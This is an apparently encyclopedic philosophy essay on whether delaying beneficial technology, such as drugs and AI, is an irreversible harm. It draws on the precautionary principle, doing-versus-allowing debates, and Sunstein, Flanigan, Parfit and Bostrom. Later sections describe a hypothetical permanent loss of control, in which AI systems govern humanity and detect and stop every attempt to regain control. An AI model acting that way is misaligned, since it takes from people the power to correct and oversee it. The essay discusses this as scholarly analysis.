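# Whether delaying beneficial technology is itself an irreversible harm

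## The argument that delay is irreversible too

The precautionary principle is a rule for decisions about technologies and other activities whose dangers are uncertain. As worded in the Rio Declaration of 1992, it holds that governments should not postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage" because full scientific certainty is lacking. The philosopher Max More, a critic of the principle, traces it in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) to the German *Vorsorgeprinzip* and complains that a wide range of environmental treaties now contain it. People have invoked or attacked it in disputes over pesticides, genetically modified crops, medicines and artificial intelligence (AI).

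The word "irreversible" in that wording rests on the argument that some technological harms cannot be corrected after they happen. On this view, society should act before they happen, even if that delays the technology.

Critics answer that delaying a technology also does irreversible harm. Patients who die while a cure is delayed cannot be brought back. If the critics are right, the irreversibility of technological harm gives no special reason to wait.

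### The reply, premise by premise

A *delay* here means that a rule, a pause or a choice makes a technology arrive or spread later than it otherwise would have. The *forgone benefit* is the welfare, including lives saved, that the technology would have produced in the meantime. A loss is *irreversible* when no later action can undo it for the people who suffered it.

Take an invented case. A treatment would save 100,000 lives a year, and a regulator's demand for further trials makes it arrive three years late. The forgone benefit is 300,000 lives. From the fourth year on, the treatment saves the same 100,000 people a year that it would have saved anyway, and none of this helps the 300,000. The critics' reply then runs:

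1. Delaying a beneficial technology costs lives and welfare.
2. No later action can undo those losses.
3. If irreversibility justifies caution about introducing a technology, it equally justifies caution about delaying one.
4. So irreversibility alone does not favour delay.

This conclusion leaves open whether the regulator was right. Suppose that without the trials there is a 10 percent chance that a hidden defect kills 2 million patients before doctors notice, and that the trials would certainly find it. Immediate release then causes 200,000 expected deaths, fewer than the 300,000 caused by the delay. If the chance is 20 percent, the expected toll rises to 400,000 and the trials are worth the delay. The deaths on both sides are equally final, so the choice depends on their probabilities and numbers. Someone who accepts the reply can still favour the trials, but cannot put the 2 million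 deaths in a special category on the ground that they are irreversible.

The argument depends heavily on what "irreversible" means in the second premise. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2010) observes in *Irreversibility* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time flows in one direction. Read that way, the premise is true, but it applies to a missed train as well as a missed cure, so it does not help anyone choose. Sunstein distinguishes two stricter readings. On the first, people avoid irreversible steps to stay flexible while the future is uncertain, and economists call the value of that flexibility *option value*. On the second, an irreversible loss is one that is distinctive in kind, perhaps unique. Deaths from a late treatment are as distinctive as deaths from a defective one, so the reply looks sound where lives are at stake on both sides. It looks weaker for forgone income,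 which people can often earn later.

### Who has made the reply

The idea predates the current debate about AI. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the editor of *American Scientist* written days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1979) attacked the demand that nobody try a new technology without a guarantee against error. He wrote that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. He argued that people learn to be safe from mistakes over time, so fewer trials leave more errors uncorrected. He also wrote that people can ration risks, but there is "no way, including inaction, to avoid them altogether".

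Wildavsky developed the letter's argument into a theory in his book *Searching for Safety* (1988). In a review, Martin Katzman picked out three of the book's claims: people can seldom gain wealth without taking risks, wealthier societies are safer and healthier, and planners undervalue *resilience* (the capacity to recover after an accident) compared with *anticipation* (preventing the accident). In one chapter, whose title comes close to naming the forgone benefit, Wildavsky set "opportunity benefits" against "opportunity risks".

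The historical record gives the first premise some support. *Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia article by Aaron and Adam Wildavsky, reports that the American death rate fell from about 1,622 per 100,000 people a year in 1900–04 to 840 in 2003. Deaths from pneumonia and influenza fell by 88 percent. The article also cites Peter Huber's estimate that for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15 percent rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. The Wildavskys argue that precaution is persuasive because its advocates assume that the regulation itself will not damage health, which they ought to prove.

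Figures like these cover a century of growth, so a regulator cannot use them to work out the harm done by a single rule. Katzman made a similar objection. He thought the link between wealth and health "undoubtedly correct on the average" but doubtful at the margin, and pointed out that people in relatively poor Utah lived much longer than people in wealthier Nevada. He added that Wildavsky had paid too little attention to better drugs and diagnostics, which weakened Wildavsky's complaint that exhaustive testing delays new medicines. The gap matters because a delayed medicine is the reply's clearest example.

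More turned the reply into a rival rule, which he drafted after a 2004 meeting of the Extropy Institute, a group devoted to technological progress. In version 1.0 of *The Proactionary Principle*, he told decision makers to count "opportunities foregone". In the 2005 revision, he asked them to count lost opportunities "as fully as direct effects" and added that the risks of technological stagnation are "at least as real" as those of advance. He puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a technology. Yet one of his tie-breaking rules gives irreversible or persistent impacts priority over transient ones. More can hold both positions if deaths from delay also count as irreversible impacts. His other tie-breakers, which give immediate threats priority over distant ones and more certain threats priority over less certain ones, then supply much of the case against delay, because the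 deaths from a missing treatment are usually nearer and better documented than the disaster the regulator fears.

Kevin Kelly takes up part of this argument on his site The Technium. He wants every evaluation of a technology to include the harm from inaction, since the status quo may do harm that only becomes visible with time. The policy analyst Adam Thierer, whose book *Permissionless Innovation* was inspired by *Searching for Safety*, has set out to extend Wildavsky's framework to the risks of AI.

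Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, considers the strongest form of the rule, which requires whoever creates a possible risk to prove it harmless and regulators to step in even without evidence that significant harm is likely. He concludes that the principle "leads in no direction at all", because in the cases that matter every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk to health or the environment. A regulator who applied the strong rule consistently to the late treatment could not approve it, because it might have a defect, and could not hold it back, because 100,000 people a year would die.

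This result is narrower than critics of precaution sometimes assume. In a shorter article for the Cato Institute, Sunstein distinguishes the strong version from a weak one that covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage. A regulator who follows the weak version can avoid the paralysis when only one option threatens such damage. The claim that delay is irreversible too matters because, if true, both options would threaten such damage and the weak version would also lead to paralysis.

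The argument that delay is irreversible too does not hold in every case. The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends precaution, objects that critics treat every choice as having equivalent risks on both sides. It gives the example of offshore drilling. If the alternative is more nuclear power plants, there are dangers either way, but if people could simply use less energy, drilling risks catastrophic and irreversible harm while the alternative carries "no appreciable risk." Whether saving energy has so little downside is arguable, but it seems right that critics have to show in each case that delay does comparable harm.

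In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) makes this argument without such qualifications. He writes that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and calls the resulting deaths a form of murder. He counts the precautionary principle among the enemies of progress and lists "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign against technology. A writer in Fortune (2023) asked about the lives that AI might end, which are just as theoretical as those it might save.

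In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that the choice about AI is "between different risky trajectories", with no safe baseline available. If humanity forgoes superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, 170,000 people will go on dying every day, or about 62 million a year, from disease, ageing and other causes. If humanity builds it, people face new dangers from the AI itself. Bostrom compares building it to surgery for severe heart disease rather than to Russian roulette. The patient may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation, and might do well to wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom then models how long humanity should wait. The daily figure measures a forgone benefit only to the extent that superintelligence would have prevented those deaths, and only from the day its cures reached patients.

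### The counter-reply

Defenders of delay can grant that the 300,000 are gone for good. Their answer concerns what society can still do after a loss. A loss is *recoverable* if society can afterwards reach the same capacity or level of welfare, though later and perhaps for other people. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic reduction of what humanity can become. A *permanent loss of control* is an outcome in which people survive but can never again decide or correct their course. With those terms the counter-reply runs:

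1. After a delay, society can usually still obtain the technology and most of its later benefits.
2. After an existential catastrophe or a permanent loss of control, nobody can correct the mistake or obtain what was lost.
3. A loss that ends the power to correct mistakes gives a stronger reason for caution than a loss that leaves this power intact.
4. So where a technology might bring about such an outcome, and delay would make it less likely, irreversibility does count in favour of delay.

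The treatment that arrives three years late fits the first premise. The delay is irreversible for the people who died and recoverable for everyone who falls ill from the fourth year on. But the defect that kills 2 million people is recoverable in the same sense, because doctors withdraw the treatment, chemists repair it, and medicine continues. The counter-reply therefore does not support a regulator who wants to hold back an ordinary drug or pesticide on grounds of irreversibility. It applies only to the few technologies that could plausibly end or permanently cripple civilisation, and using "irreversible" for both kinds of case makes the argument against ordinary technologies seem stronger than it is.

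Even for extinction, the third premise may not add anything. Counting deaths alone, killing eight billion people is 4,000 times worse than killing 2 million, and that might be enough to explain why extinction seems to call for more caution. Permanent loss of control is a better test, because everyone might survive it, perhaps in comfort. Someone who still thinks the outcome terrible is objecting to the loss of people's ability to correct mistakes, or to the loss of all they could have achieved had they kept control.

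Wildavsky's theory of learning has the same problem. Trial and error makes people safer as long as some survive each error and can still change what they do next. Wildavsky allowed for this in his 1979 letter. He wanted society to guard in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils and deal with the rest as they arose, and he described the choice between anticipation and resilience as a matter of balance.

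The two sides also tend to count different people. On a *person-affecting view*, what matters is how things go for people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. On an *impersonal view*, all welfare matters, including that of people whose existence depends on our choice. The later benefits described in the counter-reply go to others, not to the 300,000 patients, and this is hard to dismiss on a person-affecting view. On an impersonal view, the loss from extinction also includes every future life that would never begin. In 2026, Bostrom argued from a person-affecting view that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In a footnote, he cites his 2003 paper, which showed that on the impersonal view even very long delays can in theory be best if they reduce existential risk.

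### What would decide between them

The premise that delay causes deaths and reduces welfare is partly moral and partly factual. A critic of precaution who calls a regulator's delay a harm must explain why withholding a treatment differs from failing to provide one, or why the difference does not matter. Past delays are relevant to the factual part, and so are the continuing dangers that a technology would have removed.

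The critics say nobody can undo the losses from delay, and their opponents say society can recover from it. Both claims may be true because they may concern different losses. How fully society recovers depends on whether it returns to the growth path it would have followed without the delay or stays below it permanently. It also depends on whether the delay ends. If the regulator's delay lasts thirty years instead of three, the number of lives the treatment would have saved in the example rises from 300,000 to 3 million, and if the treatment never arrives, society does not recover the benefit at all.

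The critics' third premise, that delaying and acting call for equal caution, is a claim about option value as well as ethics. Waiting has option value if people learn from it and can still act on what they learn. When waiting and acting both close off options, people have to compare what each closes off. That requires estimating how much a year of delay lowers the chance of catastrophe and how many people die during that year, and deciding whether to count people not yet born.

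## Whether withholding a benefit counts as a harm

Calling delay an irreversible harm assumes that delay is a harm. When a treatment arrives late, people die whom it would have saved, but the disease kills them, and whoever held the treatment back might say that they only failed to help. Most people think harming someone is worse than failing to help them. If delay is only a failure to help, a regulator may be right to worry more about a defective drug than about a late one, even though the deaths are equally irreversible.

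### Worse off than otherwise

Delay counts as a harm on the simplest account of harm, the *counterfactual comparative account*, which Nathan Hanna (2016) defends in *Harm*. On this account, an event harms someone overall if and only if it makes them worse off than they would otherwise have been. In the invented case of the treatment that arrives three years late, each of the 300,000 patients would have lived longer without the delay. So the delay harmed each of them, whether the regulator acted or did nothing.

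Critics of the counterfactual account think it counts far too much as harm. In an example by the philosopher Ben Bradley, which Hanna discusses, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so on the counterfactual account Batman has harmed Robin, even though he only kept something he had bought.

Neil Feit, in *Harming by Failing to Benefit* (2019), accepts that failing to benefit people can harm them and calls such cases preventive harm. Duncan Purves, in *Harming as making worse off*, also compares people's situation with how they would otherwise have fared, but counts only events that make them as badly off as they are, not those that merely allow it. On Feit's view, showing that delay harms people shows little about how bad delay is, because someone who keeps their own golf clubs instead of giving them away,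 or a government that declines to double its medical research budget, harms people in the same sense. Some defenders of the comparative account concede that harm should matter less in ethics than philosophers usually think, though *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) disputes Feit's version of that concession.

Seana Shiffrin instead treats harm as a bad condition in its own right. Her paper *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* concerns cases like that of Jimmy, an example from an MIT OpenCourseWare handout that introduces the paper. Jimmy has a painful condition that he could not have been born without, so he has no healthier life to compare with his own. Shiffrin contrasts harm with a *pure benefit*, a good that neither removes nor prevents a harm. On her view, it is permissible to break an unconscious person's arm to drag them out of danger,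 but not to give them a fortune. Delaying a better television would therefore harm no one, but her asymmetry between harms and pure benefits does not excuse delaying a cure, because a cure removes a harm. Bradley (2012), in *Asymmetries in Benefiting, Harming and Creating*, doubts that anyone can defend a general asymmetry between harming and benefiting.

The counterfactual account also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose trials normally take five years and the regulator has cut them to three. Under the three-year rule, 300,000 more people die than if the treatment were released immediately, but 200,000 fewer than under the usual practice. Anyone who cites the larger figure assumes that without this rule the treatment would have gone on sale at once. In *Don't Let Medical Autonomy Become Abandonment* (Cato Unbound, 2017), Alison Bateman-House cannot foresee a reputable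 drug maker selling to patients without a system of regulatory approval, and points out that multinational drug companies stay out of the few countries that have none. If she is right, abolishing approval would not make the treatment available sooner.

*What it means for an event to harm* instead uses a historical baseline, which compares people with how they were before. By that measure, if a rule delays a labour-saving machine and incomes stay flat for three years, nobody has lost anything. A patient who dies during the delay is plainly worse off than before, but that leaves open whether the regulator or the disease caused the harm.

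People's judgments shift with the baseline even when the outcomes are identical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two plans against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Seventy-two percent preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Only 22 percent chose the certain option when it was described as 400 deaths. A critic who speaks of 300,000 deaths may be relying on the same effect, as may a regulator who speaks of 300,000 people not yet saved.

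### Blocking a rescue

Philippa Foot and Warren Quinn explain the difference between doing harm and allowing it in terms of rights. People have negative rights against interference and positive rights to aid, and overriding a negative right usually requires a stronger justification than overriding a positive one. Quinn's reason is that your body is not really yours if others may injure it whenever they would gain more than you lose.

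The distinction between killing and letting die seems to support drug approval. Its defenders can argue that selling a defective drug kills patients, while withholding a good one lets them die, so regulators should guard harder against defects. In "Responsibility and Regulation", a chapter of her book *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017), Jessica Flanigan accepts the distinction but uses it to argue against drug approval. Patients who knowingly take a risky drug consent to the risk, so a maker who discloses the dangers does not violate their rights if the drug kills them. Nobody consents to a ban. An official who stops a dying patient from buying a drug that its maker wants to sell interferes with two willing people and knows that some patients will die as a result. Flanigan argues that the official kills those patients, and compares the ban to a government seizing the food supply and rationing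 it so tightly that people starve.

If someone jumps from a burning building and an enemy pulls away the net a firefighter has placed below, the enemy seems to kill the jumper. A donor who phones to stop his accountant from giving a tenth of his income to save lives in a poor village also takes an active step that leads to deaths, yet he seems only to withhold aid. Jeff McMahan explains the difference partly by who provided the protection. On his account, removing someone else's aid is doing harm, whereas withdrawing your own is merely allowing harm if the aid still needs your effort or has not yet begun to work. By this test, a regulator that bans a beneficial drug it neither made nor owns is doing harm.

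Foot would disagree, since she classed the removal of a barrier as a way of allowing harm. Rickless, who follows her, suspects that the enemy's malice distorts people's reaction to the net, and regulators bear patients no malice. Matthew Hanser treats "preventing people from being saved" as a category of its own. He thinks it is in itself no worse than allowing harm, but worse when the resources the victim needs do not belong to the person who withholds them. Flanigan can challenge regulators without claiming that they kill, because on both McMahan's and Hanser's views, blocking a willing supplier is harder to justify than declining to help.

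Her claim about consent is more vulnerable. Jonathan Anomaly, in a review of *Pharmaceutical Freedom*, observes that traffic laws and building codes also cause some people to die and others to live, so they "kill" in the same sense. People may have reason to consent in advance to rules that benefit most of them most of the time. Flanigan replies, in effect, that patients never gave that consent, but most drivers never consented to traffic laws either. American courts have ultimately sided with regulators. In 2006 a three-judge panel of a federal appeals court ruled that terminally ill patients had a constitutional right to buy drugs that had passed the first stage of safety testing, but the full court later overturned that decision.

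### When nobody is offering the benefit

Suppose instead that the treatment is only a promising idea and the state declines to fund the research. If the money would have produced a cure, the patients end up exactly as badly off as under a ban. But no official has stopped a willing supplier, and the patients' complaint is that taxpayers did not give them something. Flanigan herself regards the allocation of scarce funds as letting people die, which fairness or overall welfare can justify. By McMahan's test, the state also lets people die if it cancels a grant before any money has gone out, because the aid was its own. A state that also forbade private donors to fund the research would again be blocking a rescue.

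A firm that postpones its own product is like Batman when he keeps the golf clubs. Flanigan grants that makers may decline to sell, and in Cato Unbound's *Respect Patients' Choices to Self-Medicate* (2017) she denies that patients have a right to any medicine at low cost. Patients who die while the firm waits may still condemn it, especially if it held the product back to raise the price, but their complaint is that it refused to help. The Joker only talks Batman into keeping the clubs, and he would have been acting like the regulator if he had stopped the delivery van instead.

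A ban on some kind of experiment might slow a technology nobody has yet invented. The ban certainly interferes with researchers, who can object on their own behalf. Patients have a weaker objection, because the ban does not block a treatment that anyone is offering them. A right to whatever others might one day invent would be a claim on other people's work. Flanigan does list deterred innovation among the ways regulation harms patients, but her argument that officials kill requires that they violate patients' rights and can foresee the deaths. Officials who hold back an experimental drug know roughly what it treats and who is dying of the disease. To foresee deaths from the ban, officials would have to predict a discovery, its success in trials, and the decisions of many firms and doctors.

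If such a loose link were enough to make an act a killing, almost any act would be one. The philosophers Mogensen and MacAskill argue that this is a problem for the distinction between doing and allowing harm, because anything a person does may cause distant deaths that nobody can foresee, so the safest course would be to do as little as possible. Counting only foreseeable deaths avoids the problem, and how to classify the ban on experiments then becomes a matter of degree. The ban looks more like a blocked rescue if the research is close to success and people already have the disease.

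### Uncertain benefits and unknown victims

Even an existing drug may not work. In one of Flanigan's examples, six patients are dying, and Mark is bringing them a drug that doctors expect to cure one patient in six and kill another. Gloria delays him, and all six die. Had he arrived, Peter would have recovered, Patty would have died of the drug and the other four would have died of the disease. Flanigan concludes that Gloria kills Peter and harms the other five by taking away their one-in-six chance of a cure. If the counterfactual account is applied to what would actually have happened, it supports Flanigan's conclusion only about Peter. The others would have died either way, so Gloria harmed them only if losing a chance is itself a harm.

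In practice, nobody can identify which patients a withheld drug would have saved. Adam Askew died of a liver disease in 2008, aged seventeen. His doctor believed that an unapproved drug, defibrotide, could cure him, but his symptoms were not severe enough for the trial. By Flanigan's account, a study the next year found that the drug cured 36 percent of younger patients with milder symptoms. At that rate, about 36 of 100 patients like him would have recovered, but nobody could say whether he would have been one of them. This uncertainty does not excuse whoever blocked the drug, just as a poisoner whose dose had a 20 percent chance of failing still kills if the victim dies. But a pathologist can find the poison afterwards, whereas no examination can show that a particular patient would have responded to a drug he never took.

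When a regulator delays a drug, a predictable number of people die, but nobody can name them. They are *statistical victims*, whereas the people paralysed by a harmful drug are *identified victims*. Flanigan holds officials responsible for the deaths their delays cause even though they cannot name the victims, just as a manufacturer who hides a drug's risks is responsible for the customers the drug harms. This seems right, since someone who fires into a crowd and kills a person is responsible for the death even without knowing who would be hit.

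Officials nonetheless have reason to treat the two groups differently. Henry Miller, a former employee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), said his team was ready to approve genetically engineered human insulin after four months. His supervisor agreed that the data were sound but refused to sign, because such a quick decision would look bad if anything went wrong. The Cato Institute partly blames the design of the system, in which regulators decide whether a drug is safe and effective for a whole market, not whether someone close to death should take the risk.

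Statistical victims can sometimes be identified later. Abigail Burroughs died of head and neck cancer in 2001, when the drug her oncologist had suggested was available only in trials for colon cancer. The FDA approved it for her type of cancer in 2006. When a rule slows a technology that nobody has invented yet, the technology may never arrive, and then nobody can identify the people it would have saved.

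### "A form of murder"

Marc Andreessen calls it murder when people die deaths that were preventable by, in the words Fortune (2023) quotes, "the AI that was prevented from existing." If that AI would have saved them, then on the counterfactual account slowing AI does harm them. But murder normally means killing someone unlawfully and on purpose, and even Flanigan, who thinks regulators kill, does not think they intend to. Her argument also depends on someone offering a drug, while Andreessen is talking about AI that does not exist. And since he condemns "any deceleration", his charge covers a government that cuts a research grant and a company that postpones its own system, neither of which blocks anyone's rescue.

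A critic of delay could argue that letting people die is as bad as killing them. The philosopher James Rachels imagined two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath, while Jones finds his cousin already drowning and watches. Rachels thought Jones was no better than Smith. Unlike Jones, though, people who want to slow AI do not want patients to die. Quinn holds that blame depends much more on motive and expected harm than on which right someone violates, and on that view the comparison with Jones fails.

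Flanigan's argument from consent does not support Andreessen's charge either. She argues that patients can accept the risks of a drug that endangers only themselves, but she supports restrictions on antibiotics because resistant bacteria endanger people who never agreed to the risk. Her reason also applies to any AI that might harm people who do not use it. It would be easier to defend the much narrower charge that a regulator blocks a rescue by banning a tested diagnostic program that its maker offers, that patients want and that endangers nobody else.

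### If only outcomes count

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, think doing harm is no worse than allowing it. For them, 300,000 deaths from a ban are as bad as 300,000 deaths from a refusal to fund research. They can agree with Andreessen that slowing AI may be as bad as killing, but then they must say the same of keeping $1,000 that a charity could have used to save lives. They must also give equal weight to any deaths that AI causes.

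In Gloria's case a consequentialist agrees with Flanigan, because six people die without the drug and five die with it. But if all six would have recovered slowly on their own, and the drug would only have sped up one recovery and killed one patient, a consequentialist who counts lives would side with Gloria. Flanigan would still object, provided the patients had agreed to the risk, and she says that approval requirements would be wrong even if they saved lives on balance. A consequentialist would keep the requirements if they saved lives on balance, after accounting for how far later benefits make up for earlier deaths.

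A consequentialist can still care about the word "harm" because it can affect behaviour. Officials whom the public blames for every bad drug but never for a late one will tend to wait too long, and describing deaths from delay as harms may correct that. If the public called those deaths murder, officials might approve dangerous drugs to avoid the accusation.

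## What can and cannot be recovered after a delay

How far later benefits make up for earlier deaths depends on who is supposed to recover, and from what. People who call a loss irreversible may be answering any of three questions:

- Can the same people get back what they lost? If not, the loss is *irreversible*.
- Can society still reach the same capacity or level of welfare? If so, the loss is *recoverable*.
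- Can someone still change the decision? If so, the decision is *revisable*.

Writers seldom say which sense of "irreversible" they mean. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, examined 91 articles that relied on these concepts and found that about three quarters never defined them. Manson (2007) distinguished thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word and asked whether each is purely descriptive or also implies a value judgment.

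### The argument from time

In the loosest sense of "irreversible", every loss is irreversible because time passes, even if what was lost can be recovered later. Sunstein (2008) gives an example in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* in which a government delays an Alaskan oil project by five years, so people don't have the oil when they otherwise would have.

Calling a delay irreversible because the lost time cannot be recovered is too broad a standard, since it makes a three-minute delay as irreversible as a three-year one. Sunstein traces this problem to how people describe an act. A government can tear up a highway it built in May, but it cannot change the fact that the road occupied the land that month. If people describe acts that narrowly, every act is irreversible by definition, and a rule against irreversible acts would forbid a government both to act and to do nothing.

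After a five-year delay, the oil is still in the ground and the company can sell it, so money can make up for much of the delay. If the late treatment were for a skin disease that itches but kills nobody, patients would itch for three more years and then get well, and a payment might leave them no worse off overall. But no payment or cure can help the 300,000 people who die in the original example. Critics can therefore give up the argument from time and still make their strongest case, which rests on those deaths.

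The length of a delay still matters. Buhr and colleagues distinguish relative irreversibility, where a change cannot reverse on a human timescale but might over a longer one, from categorical irreversibility, where no reversal is possible, as with extinction. For delay, the relevant timescale is a patient's remaining life. A ten-year wait may do little harm to a healthy thirty-year-old but last longer than a dying patient will live. Bostrom uses this point to argue that the old and the sick should generally want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy, who have time to wait for better odds of a good outcome.

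### Four cases

The table applies the three questions to the treatment that would save 100,000 people a year, and to two much larger losses.

| Case | Can the same people get back what they lost? | Can society still reach the same capacity or welfare? | Can someone still change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment arrives three years late | No, for the 300,000 who died | Yes, from the fourth year | Yes |
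| Permanent ban on the treatment | No, for those who died | Not while the ban lasts, unless another treatment appears | Only if someone can repeal it |
| Human extinction | No | No | No |
| Permanent loss of control, in comfort | They cannot get control back | Perhaps in welfare, not in self-government | No |

A regulator can shorten the three-year delay at any point but cannot backdate the approval. Society also keeps the knowledge of how to make the drug. The same is true of a defective drug that doctors can withdraw.

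Even a temporary delay can cause a permanent loss. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, observes that stars are burning fuel that an advanced civilisation could have used to support enormous numbers of lives. If a delay postponed the settlement of space, the energy burned in the meantime would be gone. But galaxies last for billions of years and realistic delays for years or decades, so the loss would be a tiny share of what humanity could still achieve, even if it is huge in absolute terms.

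A "permanent" ban on a treatment may just be one with no end date, which a legislature can repeal and society can then recover from. If nobody could ever repeal the ban, society would lose that treatment for good, though chemists might find another.

People may leave a decision in place even when they have the legal power to change it. Sunstein discusses an American environmental case in which Judge Stephen Breyer warned that officials are reluctant to tear down a project once they have built it. Approval to start building may therefore be hard to revise, even if a court later orders officials to reconsider. It could also be hard to withdraw a technology that millions of people have come to depend on, or to lift a ban after the reasons for it no longer apply.

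### Whether each side relies on one sense

The three questions suggest that both sides shift between two senses of "irreversible." Critics of precaution show that delay causes deaths, which are irreversible, then conclude that delay is as irreversible as any catastrophe. Defenders speak as if delay did nothing irreversible, when they have shown only that society can recover from a delay and change its mind.

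The charge is fair against careless versions of both arguments. Defenders who call a pause reversible have to admit that it is not reversible for people who die during it, and critics have to admit that delay and extinction are equally irreversible only in the sense that the deaths are final. The two sides can then discuss their remaining disagreement, which is about how much recovery and revision matter, without using the word "irreversible".

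Sunstein gives two interpretations of irreversibility that help show where each side is right. Under one, an effect is irreversible if restoring the earlier state is impossible or extremely difficult, so irreversibility is an aspect of how serious a harm is. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, for example, but too minor to justify a special principle against it. This interpretation favours the critics, because counting the deaths from a defective drug already takes their permanence into account.

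On the other interpretation, which is standard in economics, a step is irreversible if nobody can recover its costs, so taking it uses up an option. A firm cannot get back what it spent on advertising, but it can resell bonds it bought. This interpretation is more helpful to the defenders of delay, because a regulator who waits can usually approve a treatment next year, whereas nobody can withdraw an AI system after it has killed everyone. Yet Sunstein warns that people often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Cutting carbon emissions, for example, requires investments that nobody can recoup. Waiting also removes the option of treatment for each patient who dies in the meantime, which makes the option value of waiting harder to estimate.

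The severity of a harm and the loss of future options can call for different precautions. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) describes one principle under which regulators should pay to keep the chance to prevent an irreversible harm later, and another under which they should guard against the worst case. Extinction falls under both, but a loss of control that left everyone alive and comfortable might fall only under the first.

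Defenders of delay can answer the charge of switching between senses of "irreversible" by pointing to the row for extinction. Extinction is irreversible in every sense, whereas a delay that ends is irreversible only for the people who suffered from it, so the defenders do not need to choose the sense that suits them.

This answer compares two outcomes, but a regulator usually has to compare a near-certain loss with a risk. Suppose that releasing a technology immediately carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all eight billion people, and that a three-year delay would remove the danger but result in 300,000 deaths. Immediate release causes 80,000 expected deaths, so anyone who counts only deaths would choose it over the delay. To justify waiting, a defender has to say how much worse extinction is because society could not recover from it, and a large enough figure would reverse the result.

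Critics can also object that death is final in every sense for the person who dies. She cannot get her life back, regain her abilities or change her mind. Bostrom similarly writes of superintelligence that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", meaning that everyone now alive will die of something else. If a delay outlasts them all, society survives, but none of its present members live to see it recover. Society's ability to recover helps the defenders only if society's fate matters in addition to the fate of its present members.

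### Extinction and a comfortable loss of control

Counting only present people also hides the difference between extinction and mass death. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom in his models could stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies when superintelligence is launched. On that reading, a 10 percent chance that all eight billion people die is equivalent to the certain death of 800 million, because the expected number of deaths is the same. But if 800 million die, more than seven billion people are left who can rebuild and decide never to take such a risk again, which is impossible after extinction.

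Humanity could end without anyone being worse off if everyone freely chose to have no children. Parfit (2017) considers the principle that an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for no one, which would imply that ending human history in this way was not wrong. Parfit thinks such principles are "deeply mistaken", given what later generations could achieve over millions of years. Since this ending would have no victims, anyone who agrees with him must care whether humanity continues, apart from any harm to people now alive. Someone who disagrees can still think violent extinction is terrible, but mainly because of what it does to its victims.

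Permanent loss of control to AI and existential catastrophe overlap, but they are not the same. AI systems could run the world without killing anyone, feed and cure everyone, and never again let people change how they do it. Welfare might be higher than it is today. This would still be an existential catastrophe if the systems held humanity at a fixed level for ever. It might not be one if they went on to build a flourishing civilisation that people would have been glad to choose.

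One objection to the comfortable world is that the comfort might end. If the arrangement had a 0.1 percent chance of turning bad each year, it would have about a 63 percent chance of doing so within a thousand years, and nobody could then correct it. On this view, the power to revise decisions is insurance against that outcome, so a guarantee of lasting comfort would remove the objection.

Other people would object even with the guarantee, because they value self-government for its own sake. They would not accept comfort as a substitute for control, just as some environmentalists Sunstein discusses think no artificial watercourse could replace a wild river. He points out that people still make trade-offs between irreplaceable goods and other things, so someone who values self-government in this way might accept a small risk of losing it to save enough lives.

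People also deliberately give up the power to change their minds. Sunstein mentions Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could not steer towards the Sirens, and constitutions, which bind later governments. But the crew untied Ulysses once the danger had passed, and most constitutions allow amendments. A permanent loss of control offers no such way out, and people might never have agreed to it.

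Extinction is categorical in the sense that Buhr and colleagues describe, but it is harder to be sure that a loss of control is permanent. A regime can last two hundred years, seem permanent to everyone living under it, and then collapse. A defender of delay who treats loss of control as equal to extinction has to explain why people could never regain control, for instance because the systems would detect and stop every attempt.

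### Whether later benefits make up for earlier deaths

Benefits that come after a delay do not make up for the loss it caused, because the treatment would have saved the later patients anyway. Calling the loss recoverable may therefore be misleading. To justify the delay, the regulator has to point to something the delay prevented.

Suppose the trials find the hidden defect and save 2 million patients. A defender of the delay might claim that this benefit *compensates* for the burden or that it *morally outweighs* it. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1973) distinguishes these claims in an essay on personal identity, because only compensation requires the same person to receive both the benefit and the burden. He imagines a child who must go through some hardship, either for his own greater benefit as an adult or for a similar benefit to someone else. Most people think it matters who benefits.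 If someone else does, the child is not compensated, although the benefit may still be large enough to justify the hardship. Likewise, saving 2 million patients cannot compensate the 300,000 who died waiting, but it may outweigh their deaths.

The philosopher John Rawls, whom Parfit quotes, rejects reasoning that balances the gains and losses of different people. A critic of delay might use this objection to argue that nobody should die waiting for a drug so that others can be safer. But early release also puts some patients at risk for the sake of others, and the figure of 170,000 deaths a day is itself a sum of different people's losses. A critic who relies on such totals cannot consistently reject balancing only when it favours delay. Anyone who rejects balancing altogether needs another way to choose, such as Flanigan's appeal to patients' consent.

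Parfit suggests that the boundaries between lives may matter less than Rawls thinks. On what he calls the Complex View, being the same person over time consists only of bodily and psychological continuity, and the psychological connections can weaken over the years. A child and the adult he becomes may then be less closely connected than people assume. Nobody could compensate the 300,000 even so, but this might count for less when weighed against the lives saved. Parfit says the Complex View supports this conclusion without proving it. If we instead demand fairness between the stages of a single life, even a patient who recovers after a three-year wait might have a complaint on behalf of the years spent ill.

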